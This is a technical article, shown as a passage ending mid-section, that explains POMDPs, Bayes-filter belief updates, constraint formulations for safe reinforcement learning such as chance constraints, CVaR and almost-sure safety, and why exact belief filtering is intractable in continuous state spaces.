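# Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability: Why Belief Estimation Is Hard in Continuous State Spaces

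## Acting on a hidden state: POMDPs, beliefs and the Bayes filter

Safe reinforcement learning under partial observability is the study of agents that must learn to act well and avoid danger when their sensors give only noisy, incomplete information about the world. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour. Under partial observability, the agent never directly observes what makes an action dangerous, such as a robot's true position or how ill a patient really is. The standard remedy is to keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible true states, and to choose actions based on it. The agent can compute this belief exactly with a few multiplications when there are only a handful of possible states, but exact computation is rarely possible when states are continuous,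 as positions and velocities are. The agent must then approximate the belief, and errors in the approximation carry over to any risk estimate based on it.

### A robot near a staircase

A cleaning robot might work in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. Cells 1 and 3 each have a door, and cell 2 has only bare wall. A wall closes the left end of the corridor, and a staircase leads down just past cell 3. The robot can drive left, drive right or wait. Its wheels slip, so each attempt to drive moves it one cell with probability 0.9 and leaves it in place with probability 0.1.

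If the robot always knew its cell, this would be a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. In an example from Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1 that arrives 15 steps from now counts for 0.86. The cleaning robot might earn a small reward for each cell it cleans and a large penalty for a fall.

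The robot does not know its cell, though. It has a door sensor, and the sensor makes mistakes: it reads "door" with probability 0.8 beside a door and with probability 0.2 beside bare wall. Adding the sensor turns the MDP into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which consists of

$$(S, A, T, R, \Omega, Z, \gamma).$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations and $Z(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Most authors also specify an initial belief $b_0$. An MDP is the special case in which the observation equals the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research into artificial intelligence. Its running example is a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner.

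For a fixed observation, $Z$ is a function of the hidden state and is called the observation likelihood. For the reading "door", its values in cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. These sum to 1.8; they don't have to sum to one, because each is the probability of the same reading given that the robot is in a different cell.

### Why the latest reading is not enough

Suppose the sensor reads "door" and the robot must decide whether to drive right, which is harmless in cell 1 but sends it down the stairs in cell 3. Both cells produce the same reading, a problem Murphy's survey calls perceptual aliasing, so a policy that uses only the latest reading must treat them alike. Kaelbling and colleagues note that some randomness helps a memoryless agent a little, because it gives the agent a chance of taking the right action in each place and keeps it from getting stuck in loops. But a robot that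 drives right on half of its "door" readings will eventually do so in cell 3.

So the robot needs memory. It could store every action and observation so far without losing information, but that record grows at each step, and a policy would need an action for every possible record. The theory of a better approach goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). The survey *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021) recounts that Åström looked for the controller that minimises cost given all observations up to the present, rather than fixing the controller's form in advance as control engineers often do. The solution first estimates the state from the observations, then computes the action from that estimate.

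The belief $b(s)$ is the probability of each state $s$ given all past actions and observations. It is a sufficient statistic for control, meaning that the full history adds nothing useful for choosing actions. By the Markov property, once the current state is fixed, the past has no further bearing on the future. The probability of any future sequence of observations and rewards, under any plan, is therefore an average over current states, weighted by $b$. Two histories that lead to the same belief give every plan the same distribution of outcomes, so the same plan is best after both.

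Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state the requirement as two conditions on a summary of the history. Together with the next action, the summary must determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's next value. The belief meets both conditions, but a window of the last few observations, a common shortcut, generally does not. For example, after the cleaning robot has waited five times in cell 3, a window of five observations contains only "door" readings and no longer includes the drive that brought it there.

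### One step of the filter

The belief would be of little use if the robot had to recompute it from the whole history each time. It doesn't. The old belief $b$, the action $a$ and the new observation $o$ are enough to produce the new belief $b'$. Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(s') = P(s' \mid b, a, o) = \frac{P(o \mid s', a, b)\; P(s' \mid a, b)}{P(o \mid a, b)}.$$

Two simplifications follow from the model. The reading depends on where the robot is now and what it just did, so the first factor is just $Z(o \mid s', a)$. The second factor, the probability of arriving in $s'$, is a sum over all the places the robot could have come from. Putting these in gives the Bayes filter:

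$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s), \qquad b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\, \bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar b(s'')}.$$

The left equation predicts the new belief by applying the transition model to the old one. The right equation corrects this prediction by multiplying it by the observation likelihood and dividing by the evidence, which makes the new belief sum to one. The evidence is also useful in itself because it is the probability that the model assigned to this observation before it arrived.

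Suppose the robot in the corridor starts in cell 1 or cell 2 with equal probability, so $b = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$, and drives right. It ends up in cell 1 only if it started there and slipped, with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. It ends up in cell 2 if it moved from cell 1 or slipped in cell 2, with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. It ends up in cell 3 if it moved from cell 2, with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. (A complete model would have a fourth state for the foot of the stairs, but the robot can't reach it in this step because it doesn't start in cell 3.) Then the sensor reads "door".

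| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted belief after driving right | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Likelihood of "door" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Prediction × likelihood | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.50 (the evidence) |
| New belief | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1 |

With $n$ cells, the whole update takes about $n^2$ multiplications for the prediction and about $n$ more for the correction, so a computer can easily handle even a building with a few thousand cells. The reading "door" fits cells 1 and 3 equally well, yet the new belief puts nine times as much weight on cell 3 as on cell 1. That difference comes entirely from the previous belief, which the prediction carries forward.

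If the sensor had read "no door" instead, the products would have been 0.01, 0.40 and 0.09, and the new belief would have been $(0.02,\ 0.80,\ 0.18)$. This case matters more for safety, because a robot that acted as if it were in the most probable cell, now cell 2, would drive right. But it stands at the top of the stairs with probability 0.18, and the drive succeeds with probability 0.9, so the chance of a fall is about 16%. Kaelbling and colleagues argue more generally that the most probable state is not a sufficient basis for action, because an agent must account for its own uncertainty.

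One sensible response is to wait and read the sensor again. If the errors are independent from one reading to the next, a second "no door" lowers the probability of cell 3 from 0.18 to about 0.05, while a "door" raises it to 0.45. In a POMDP, waiting for another reading is an ordinary action. A good policy weighs the delay against the effect on the belief.

Kaelbling and colleagues worked through a similar example with four cells, one of them a recognisable goal, in which each drive goes the wrong way one time in ten. Their robot starts with equal probability in each of the three other cells. After it drives east twice without seeing the goal, 0.736 of the belief is in the easternmost cell, but 0.1 is still in the westernmost. Further steps can't remove all of the doubt while the goal stays out of sight, because any drive could have gone the wrong way.

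### The belief as a state

Nothing about the belief is hidden from the robot, which computes it. That suggests a change of viewpoint: treat the belief itself as the state of a new decision process. This belief MDP has the same actions as the original problem, and the Bayes filter supplies its transitions. In the corridor, driving right from $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0)$ leads to the belief $(0.08,\ 0.20,\ 0.72)$ with probability 0.5, the evidence for "door", and to $(0.02,\ 0.80,\ 0.18)$ with probability 0.5, the evidence for "no door". The reward for an action is its average over the belief, $\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s) R(s,a)$. The best achievable return from belief $b$ then satisfies

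$$V(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \rho(b,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, V(b'_{a,o}) \Big],$$

where $b'_{a,o}$ is the belief that the filter returns after action $a$ and observation $o$.

The reward $\rho$ is the true expected reward when the filter uses a correct model, because the belief then matches the true frequencies. Kaelbling and colleagues give this answer to the concern that the agent seems to earn a reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. If the model is wrong, a policy can score well in the belief MDP by leading the agent to believe falsely that it is in a good state.

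The conversion also makes the state space infinite. The corridor has three states, but its belief MDP has one for each way of splitting a probability of 1 among the three cells. Listing all plans is impractical because there are too many. A plan is a tree that specifies an action for every sequence of readings. By the formula in *Exact Belief State Planning*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, three actions and two readings allow 27 two-step plans and about 600 trillion five-step plans.

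Small problems remain solvable because of the shape of $V$. The value of any fixed plan is an average of its values in each state, weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. Over a finite horizon, $V$ is the maximum of these linear functions. Most plans do not attain that maximum at any belief and can be discarded. In the chapter's example, which also has three actions and two observations, only two of the 27 two-step plans remain.

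### Learning, filtering and planning

Discussions of partial observability often conflate learning, filtering and planning. Learning estimates the transition model, the observation model and the reward from data. Filtering uses a given model to compute the belief from the history. Planning uses both the model and the belief to choose an action. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, observe that most methods make one of these tasks tractable but leave the others computationally demanding or without a guarantee.

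The Bayes filter updates the belief as new data arrive, but unlike learning, it never revises $T$ or $Z$. Suppose the robot's door sensor has worn out and now detects a real door only half the time, while the model still sets that probability at 0.8. After the drive and a "no door" reading, the filter returns 0.18 for cell 3, as before, but the correct figure is about 0.35. The arithmetic is exact, yet the result understates the danger by about half. *Beliefs*, another chapter of the same textbook, advises using simpler models with more spread-out distributions where the true ones are poorly known, to keep the estimates from becoming overconfident.

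Learning is harder in a POMDP than in an MDP because the training data contain no states. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model starts from ten recorded runs and writes candidate programs for the transition, observation and reward models and for the initial belief. A particle filter, which represents the belief by weighted sample states, tracks the beliefs that each candidate implies, and the system scores the candidate by how well those beliefs account for the recorded observations. A separate planner then uses the chosen model. Filtering therefore takes place inside learning, which probably explains some of the confusion between the two, but it is a different computation with its own errors.

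Planning can go wrong even when the model and the belief are both perfect. QMDP, a popular shortcut, values each action as if the state would become visible right afterwards, so an agent that plans this way assigns no value to waiting for a second sensor reading. Tan and Xu use QMDP only at the end of a short search through possible future beliefs, and they prove that the resulting bias shrinks geometrically with the depth of the search. Their bound on the total loss has separate terms for errors in the learned model, particle filter error, the planner's sampling error and the QMDP bias. Adding particles reduces the particle filter error but doesn't correct errors in the model.

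Sinha and Mahajan point out that the belief depends on the model, so it is unavailable in model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy without estimating $T$ or $Z$. These agents keep some other summary of the history instead.

### When the cells become a continuum

A real robot does not live in cells. Its position along the corridor is a number $x$ in metres, and its heading and speed are further numbers. The Bayes filter keeps its form, with integrals in place of sums:

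$$b'(x') = \frac{Z(o \mid x', a) \int T(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x)\, dx}{\int Z(o \mid x'', a) \int T(x'' \mid x, a)\, b(x)\, dx\, dx''}.$$

Most of the theory still holds in continuous state spaces. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024), a review of the mathematics for general state spaces, gives as a standard result that the belief remains sufficient for finite-horizon problems and for a large class of discounted ones. But the belief the robot has to store and update, which was three numbers in the corridor, is now a density, a function with a value at every point. The probability of standing within 20 centimetres of the top step is the area under that function over the last 20 centimetres of floor. If the motion and the sensor are both linear with Gaussian noise and the first belief is Gaussian, every later belief is Gaussian too, and a mean and a covariance describe it completely.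 Outside that case and a few others, the integrals in the update generally have no closed form, and each update has to start from the function the last one produced.

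## What "safe" means when the state is uncertain

Few designers would accept the cleaning robot's 16% chance of a fall. Whether a 1% chance would be acceptable depends on what the designer means by "safe", and researchers use the word for several different requirements. The simplest approach is to add a penalty to the reward, as in the corridor, but the designer must then guess which penalty leads to a tolerable number of falls. Many safe reinforcement learning methods instead search for the policy with the highest return among those that keep some measure of danger below a limit. A policy can stay below the limit on one measure and still be very dangerous according to another.

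### A limit on the average cost

A constrained POMDP adds a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ to the model and bounds its expected discounted sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, b_0\Big] \le d.$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of this form to its similarity to the return. A weighted sum of reward and cost is itself a reward, so existing algorithms can optimise it while a second update adjusts the weight.

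An average can hide a bad decision. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A earns more but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's terrain sensor is right 80% of the time.

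A rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which meets the limit of 5. But half the time its sensor reads "rocky", which raises the probability of rocks to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A to 8. The optimal policy still sends the rover into tunnel A, because the expected cost is 2 in the other half of cases and the average stays at 5. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction. The behavior follows from the definition of the problem, so a better solver won't remove it. If the rover replanned after the "rocky" reading with the same limit of 5, it would pick tunnel B and abandon its original plan.

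Their remedy is to reapply the limit after every possible history, so that the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the original bound. The rover must then take tunnel B after "rocky". It may still enter tunnel A after "not rocky", where it will find rocks one time in five.

Limits on probability have the same weakness. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) argues that a chance constraint set only at the start ignores how the risk is spread over future beliefs. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) concludes that a cumulative constraint averaged over observation sequences is not enough to ensure safety.

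### One step or the whole run

A chance constraint limits the probability of entering the unsafe set $U$. It can apply to each step separately. In *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (2019), safety at a given time means that the belief mass on the unsafe states is below a constant. For continuous states that reads

$$b_t(U) = \int_U b_t(s)\, ds \le \delta.$$

Or it can apply to the whole trajectory:

$$P\big(s_t \in U \text{ for some } t \le T \mid b_0, \pi\big) \le \Delta.$$

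The probability on the left is called execution risk. *RAO* (Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) derived it systematically for POMDPs. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) points out that users can easily set such limits, because industries such as aviation already state their requirements as failure probabilities.

If the risk of a violation is 1% at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Hidden states tend to break this independence. For example, a robot's map might be wrong with probability 1%, and the robot might spend the whole 100-step run inside a forbidden zone if the map is wrong and never enter it otherwise. The risk at each step is still 1%, but the risk over the whole run is now 1% too. The expected number of steps in violation is 1 in both cases,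 so a per-step limit and a limit on expected cumulative cost treat them alike, even though the whole-run risk is about 63 times higher when the steps are independent.

By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the per-step probabilities, even if violations at different steps are dependent. Allowing 0.01% at each of 100 steps therefore keeps the total at or below 1%. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality to show that a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is a conservative substitute for a whole-run limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits are not equivalent. For the robot with the doubtful map, the substitute is a hundred times too strict. It also fails for endless runs, because any fixed allowance per step adds up to infinity. *Learning-Based Stochastic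 Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes solving the infinite-horizon problem without conservative approximations as an open challenge.

Planners can also calculate the risk over a whole run step by step. Moss and colleagues combine the failure probability $p$ of the current step with a neural network's estimate $p'$ of the probability of failing later, as $p + (1-p)p'$. This is exact if $p'$ is the probability of later failure given that the current step succeeds, but their derivation instead assumes that current and later failures are independent. For the robot with the doubtful map, that would count the same 1% again at every step, making the result too high. If surviving one step makes failure at the next more likely, the result would be too low.

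Another way to connect the two limits is to make failure permanent in the model, so that a fallen robot stays fallen. The belief mass on the unsafe states at the final step then includes every earlier failure.

Under a whole-run limit, the usual objective can also reward failure. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) observe that this objective averages the running cost over all trajectories, safe and unsafe, and that a failed trajectory can have a low cost. For example, a crashed quadcopter no longer drains its battery, so the optimal policy may cause crashes, up to the permitted number, to save energy. Schmid and colleagues avoid this by minimising the expected cost of the safe trajectories alone.

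### How bad the worst cases are

Once a designer has put both a scratched wheel and a fall down the stairs in the unsafe set, a chance constraint counts them the same. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes severity into account. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, use the general definition

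$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_{w} \Big\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X-w)^+\big] \Big\},$$

where $X$ is the random cost and $(X-w)^+$ is the amount by which it exceeds $w$, or zero if it doesn't. A CVaR bound requires this number to stay below a chosen limit.

If a belief puts 2% of its mass on states of cost 100 and the rest on states of cost 0, the expected cost is 2. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the worst 5% of the belief consists of the 2% with cost 100 and 3% with cost 0, so the average over it is $(0.02 \times 100)/0.05 = 40$. The formula gives the same value, since for $w$ between 0 and 100 the expression in braces is $w + 20 \times 0.02 \times (100 - w) = 40 + 0.6w$, which is smallest at $w = 0$. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the expected cost of 2, and with $\alpha$ at 0.02 or below it is 100.

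A common shortcut averages all costs above the value at risk, the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. That threshold is 0 in this example, so the shortcut gives 100 instead of 40. The shortcut is valid for continuous distributions, but the cost here takes only two values.

Value at risk is a poor safety measure by itself. In this example, it stays at 0 whether the bad states cost 100 or 100,000, while CVaR rises from 40 to 40,000. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) makes the general criticism that value at risk identifies only the threshold of the extreme losses, not their size. However, CVaR can magnify an error in a particle filter's cost distribution by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. It also adds little when the cost is 1 inside $U$ and 0 outside, because it then equals $b(U)/\alpha$, capped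 at 1, and a bound on it is a rescaled chance constraint.

### Hidden danger now, chance events later

A POMDP contains two kinds of uncertainty, and a risk measure can cover one while averaging over the other. The agent may not know its current state, and even if it does, it can't be sure what will happen next. Pariente and Indelman compare three ways to apply CVaR: to the total return (static CVaR), to the value of the next belief (dynamic CVaR), and to the immediate cost under the current belief (their own method).

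Two robots show the difference. The first has the belief above, with 2% of its mass on states with an immediate cost of 100, and all later costs are zero. The second knows it is in a harmless state, but on the next step there is a 2% probability that its wheels will slip and carry it into a state with a cost of 100. It will observe which state it reaches. The figures below use $\alpha = 0.05$ and no discounting.

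| Where CVaR applies | Robot with hidden danger now | Robot with a possible slip next |
|---|---|---|
| Total return (static) | 2 | 40 |
| Value of the next belief (dynamic) | 2 | 40 |
| Immediate cost under the belief | 40 | 2 |

In Pariente and Indelman's formulation, the static method misses the hidden danger because it averages each step's cost over the belief before applying CVaR. A static CVaR of the costs the robots actually incur would be 40 for both.

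This distinction matters in practice because another sensor reading can reduce the first risk but can't rule out a slip that hasn't happened yet. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, therefore treat information gathering as a requirement of the problem. A robot too unsure of its position can't confirm that it has reached its goal or guarantee that it will stay safe. Their test robot bumps into walls to work out where it is.

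### Safety with certainty, and getting somewhere

Almost-sure safety requires the probability of ever entering the unsafe set to be exactly zero. As *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) explains, this depends only on the belief support, the set of states that are still possible, and not on their probabilities. Shields rely on this. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) leaves probabilities out from the start and tracks only the states that fit the history.

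Such a strict requirement can bring an agent to a halt. The cleaning robot starts in cell 1 or 2, so its first drive to the right can't make it fall. After that, it could be in cell 3, and this always remains possible because the door sensor never rules a cell out and any drive to the left may slip. A robot that must be certain of its safety can therefore drive right only once.

Accepting a tiny risk instead of none doesn't always help. *Revelations* (2024) proves that in a finite POMDP, if policies can make the risk of failure arbitrarily small, then some policy makes it zero. This is because if no policy is perfectly safe, every policy has a path to failure of at most $2^n - 1$ steps, where $n$ is the number of states, so the risk can't fall below some positive minimum.

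An agent can satisfy any of these requirements by doing nothing, if standing still is harmless. Safe reachability also requires the agent to reach a goal, avoiding the unsafe set on the way. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the strict version, in which the agent must reach the goal with probability 1 and the unsafe set with probability 0. If cell 3 were the cleaning robot's goal, the one drive it is permitted would get it there with probability 0.45 at best. Looser versions set thresholds on both probabilities, but for general POMDPs without a time limit, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy meets a threshold for reaching a goal.

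*Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) therefore fixes a maximum number of steps. It also defines the objective in terms of beliefs. Whatever the agent observes, it must reach a belief that assigns enough probability to the goal, and every earlier belief must assign little probability to unsafe states.

Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks up a cup with its left or right hand. Either hand causes a collision with probability 0.1. The left hand succeeds with probability 0.9 and the right with 0.85, so the optimal policy under a constrained or chance-constrained POMDP uses the left. But if the robot uses its left hand and then sees that the hand is empty, the probability of a collision rises to 0.28, above the limit of 0.2. Only the right hand keeps every possible belief within the limits, and they argue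 that it gives the better guarantee.

This is less convincing than the cave example, because the rover could still turn away from the rocks after its bad reading. The kitchen robot has already made its grasp, and the chance of a collision was the same with either hand. A robot that never checked its left hand would stay at 0.1 and satisfy the limit, so a limit on every belief can penalise an agent for finding out that something has gone wrong.

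### During learning or only afterwards

All of these requirements apply to a given policy, but a learning agent tries many policies before it finds a good one. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they guarantee safety during training or only after convergence. Of the online algorithms they list for limits on expected cumulative cost, only DOPE guarantees safety during training, but most of the algorithms they list for limits that must hold with certainty at every step do.

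Even a guarantee that covers training may allow more harm than it seems to. Mestres and colleagues bound the constraint violation of every policy in a training run, with high probability, when the agent can see the full state. The bound is the bias of the estimates plus a sampling error that shrinks as the number of trial runs per policy grows. Suppose that the constraint allows collisions in 1% of episodes and that training takes 100 updates with 1,000 episodes each. About 1,000 collisions could then occur during training even if every policy satisfied the constraint. Collisions in simulation do no physical harm, and Mestres and colleagues transferred their policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone.

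*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) treats the harder case of a hidden state and an unknown model. It bounds the average constraint violation over the training run, so early policies can still be dangerous. Partial observability makes this early phase worse for any agent that relies on a belief, because the belief depends on a model the agent is still learning.

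### Does safety need the belief?

The case for keeping a belief goes roughly like this:

1. Danger depends on the hidden state.
2. The agent knows only the history of its actions and observations.
3. So it must infer the risk of an action from the history.
4. The belief contains everything that the history reveals about the state, so a safe agent needs the belief.

The first premise fails if the designer's list of state variables is incomplete. For example, if a motor overheats after long use and the state omits its temperature, judging whether the motor is safe requires knowing its past use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) address this problem by training a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past inputs, on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe to predict whether a trajectory is safe. In their experiments,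 a policy that saw only the current state could not fully comply with the constraint, so they also gave it the network's summary.

A limit on accumulated cost causes a similar problem, because an agent that has used up most of its allowance must be more careful than one in the same state with more left. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) lets the policy depend on facts about the trajectory as well as the state. In both cases the premise becomes true again if the state includes the missing variable, but the belief must then cover that variable as well as position.

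The second premise holds when the agent acts, as long as "observations" includes any cost or alarm signal it receives. It need not hold during training, when a simulator or a human can label outcomes that the agent will later have to predict.

The inference in the third step is hard to avoid, but for almost-sure safety it can produce a set of possible states instead of a probability.

The fourth step is the weakest because the belief is sufficient but not necessary for estimating risk. The risk of one action is a single number, $\sum_s b(s)\, P(\text{violation} \mid s, a)$, and many different beliefs give the same number. For the cleaning robot, the chance of falling on the next drive to the right is 0.9 times the probability the belief assigns to cell 3, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided between cells 1 and 2.

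That division matters when the robot considers more than one drive. The beliefs $(0.02,\ 0.80,\ 0.18)$ and $(0.82,\ 0,\ 0.18)$ both give a 16% chance of a fall on the next drive. Over two drives, the chance is 83% for the first belief and 18% for the second. An agent that stored only the risk for the next drive could not use it to calculate the risk for the drive after that.

It could, however, re-estimate each risk from recent history. Zaccaria and colleagues assume that each new action and observation multiplies the past's influence on the belief by at most $1-\kappa$. They show that using a window of the last $l$ steps instead of the full history then changes the expected cumulative cost by at most $2(1-\kappa)^l/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and costs of at most 1 per step, the total can't exceed 100. To bring the error bound below 1, the window must cover 15 steps if $\kappa =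 0.5$ and 94 if $\kappa = 0.1$. The number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length, so this works best when the past's influence shrinks quickly.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, learn the risk directly. Their system uses a window of recent history to predict how likely each action is to cause a violation soon. It rules out actions whose predicted risk is above a threshold, and if that rules out every action, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. They tested it on simulated diabetes patients, whose meals and delayed insulin response are hidden from the controller. It kept blood sugar in the target range for 82.0% of the time in adults and 71.6% in adolescents. That was better than a planner that used beliefs, and it took about a tenth of the computing time. The planner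 did reduce dangerously low blood sugar in adolescents, but it left them above the target range for much longer. Liu and colleagues claim only that a short-term risk estimate can replace beliefs in tasks like these.

Learning a risk estimate also requires examples of the events it is meant to help prevent. Liu and colleagues could get these from virtual patients, and Low and Kumar collected theirs by first training an agent with no safety constraint. By contrast, an agent with a good model and a belief can compute the risk of a fall it has never experienced.

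## Why the exact filter has no finite form in continuous spaces

For a robot whose position $x$ is continuous, the two steps of the Bayes filter are

$$\bar b(x') = \int T(x' \mid x, a)\, b(x)\, dx, \qquad b'(x') = \frac{Z(o \mid x', a)\, \bar b(x')}{\int Z(o \mid x'', a)\, \bar b(x'')\, dx''}.$$

The robot must compute the integral on the left separately for each point $x'$ in the corridor. The integral on the right is the evidence, a single number. Both formulas assume that the robot can evaluate $T$ and $Z$ at any point, which is often false in practice. Even when it can, the new belief is usually a more complicated function than the old one.

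A computer can store a function exactly only if a finite list of numbers determines it. Exact filtering therefore needs a family of densities, described by a fixed number of parameters, that contains the predicted belief and the new belief whenever it contains the old one, whatever the robot does and observes. Chaleyat-Maurel and Genon-Catalot, in *Computable infinite dimensional filters with applications to discretized diffusion processes*, call a model with such a family a finite-dimensional filter system. The filter then reduces to a rule for updating the parameters. With finitely many states, such a family always exists, because one probability per state describes any belief. *Closed-form Filtering for Non-linear Systems* (2024) gives one other standard exception, the linear model with Gaussian noise.

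### The Kalman filter

Suppose the robot measures its position in metres from the centre of a long corridor, and its belief is $N(0, 4)$, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. A sensor reports the position plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the reading is 3. Prior times likelihood is

$$e^{-x^2/8}\; e^{-(3-x)^2/2} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-2.4)^2/(2 \times 0.8)},$$

so the new belief is $N(2.4,\ 0.8)$. It is Gaussian again because the sum of two quadratics in the exponent is a quadratic.

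*A Guided Tour of the Equations of Nonlinear Filtering for Diffusion Processes* (Campillo and Corso, 2026) traces the general rule to a standard formula for jointly Gaussian variables. The Kalman gain, which is the weight given to the reading, equals the covariance of state and reading divided by the variance of the reading. Here the gain is $4/(4+1) = 0.8$, so the mean moves 80% of the way from 0 to 3, and the variance falls by 80%, from 4 to 0.8.

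The prediction step also keeps the belief Gaussian. If the robot drives one metre to the right and its wheels add noise of variance 0.2, the predicted belief is $N(3.4,\ 1.0)$. Two numbers are enough to describe the robot's belief however long it runs. A drone whose state has 12 dimensions needs 12 numbers for the mean and 78 for the covariance, or 90 in total.

The reading affects only the mean. As Campillo and Corso point out, the robot could compute all its future covariances before it receives any observations. This is convenient, but it also means that an absurd reading doesn't make the robot less confident. A reading of 30 would be more than 13 standard deviations from the model's prediction, yet the variance would still fall to 0.8.

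### A sensor that reports only distance

Now replace the sensor with one that reports the distance from the centre, $|x|$, with the same noise. The reading is again 3. The belief becomes

$$b'(x) \;\propto\; e^{-x^2/8}\; e^{-(3-|x|)^2/2} \;\propto\; e^{-(|x|-2.4)^2/1.6}.$$

The belief has two equal peaks, at $+2.4$ and $-2.4$. Its mean is 0, where the density is $e^{-3.6}$, or about 3%, of its peak value. Its variance is about 6.6, up from the robot's initial 4, even though the reading was informative. A mean and a variance are no longer enough to describe the belief, since a Gaussian with those values would peak at 0, where the belief has little density.

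The robot has to keep both humps because it might find out later which one is correct. If it drives a metre to the right with the same wheel noise as before, the humps move to about $3.4$ and $-1.4$, which are different distances from the centre. A second reading of 3.4 then moves most of the belief to the right-hand hump but leaves about 27% on the left-hand one.

A larger family of densities can represent the belief exactly in some cases where the robot stays still. Take a sensor that reports the squared distance with noise of variance 1. The logarithm of its likelihood is $o x^2 - x^4/2$ plus a constant, so as long as the robot stays still, the belief keeps the form $\exp(\theta_1 x^2 + \theta_2 x^4)$ however many readings arrive. Each reading adds $o$ to $\theta_1$ and $-1/2$ to $\theta_2$. *Conjugate continuous-discrete projection filter via sparse-Grid quadrature* (2025) gives the general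 condition that the log-likelihood must be a combination of the same functions that define the family.

But the prediction step takes the belief out of this family. Once the robot moves with Gaussian noise, the exponent of the predicted belief contains a term that grows like $|x|^{4/3}$, and no polynomial has such a term. Adding higher powers of $x$ to the family only produces other fractional powers.

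### Between readings

Many robots move continuously while their sensors report at separate instants. *On a class of constrained Bayesian filters and their numerical implementation* (2025) calls estimation in this setting continuous-discrete filtering. The usual model of the motion is a stochastic differential equation,

$$dX_t = f(X_t)\, dt + g(X_t)\, dW_t,$$

where the drift $f$ is the average velocity at each position, $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter, and $g$ sets its strength. Between readings, the density $p(x,t)$ of the belief obeys the Fokker–Planck equation:

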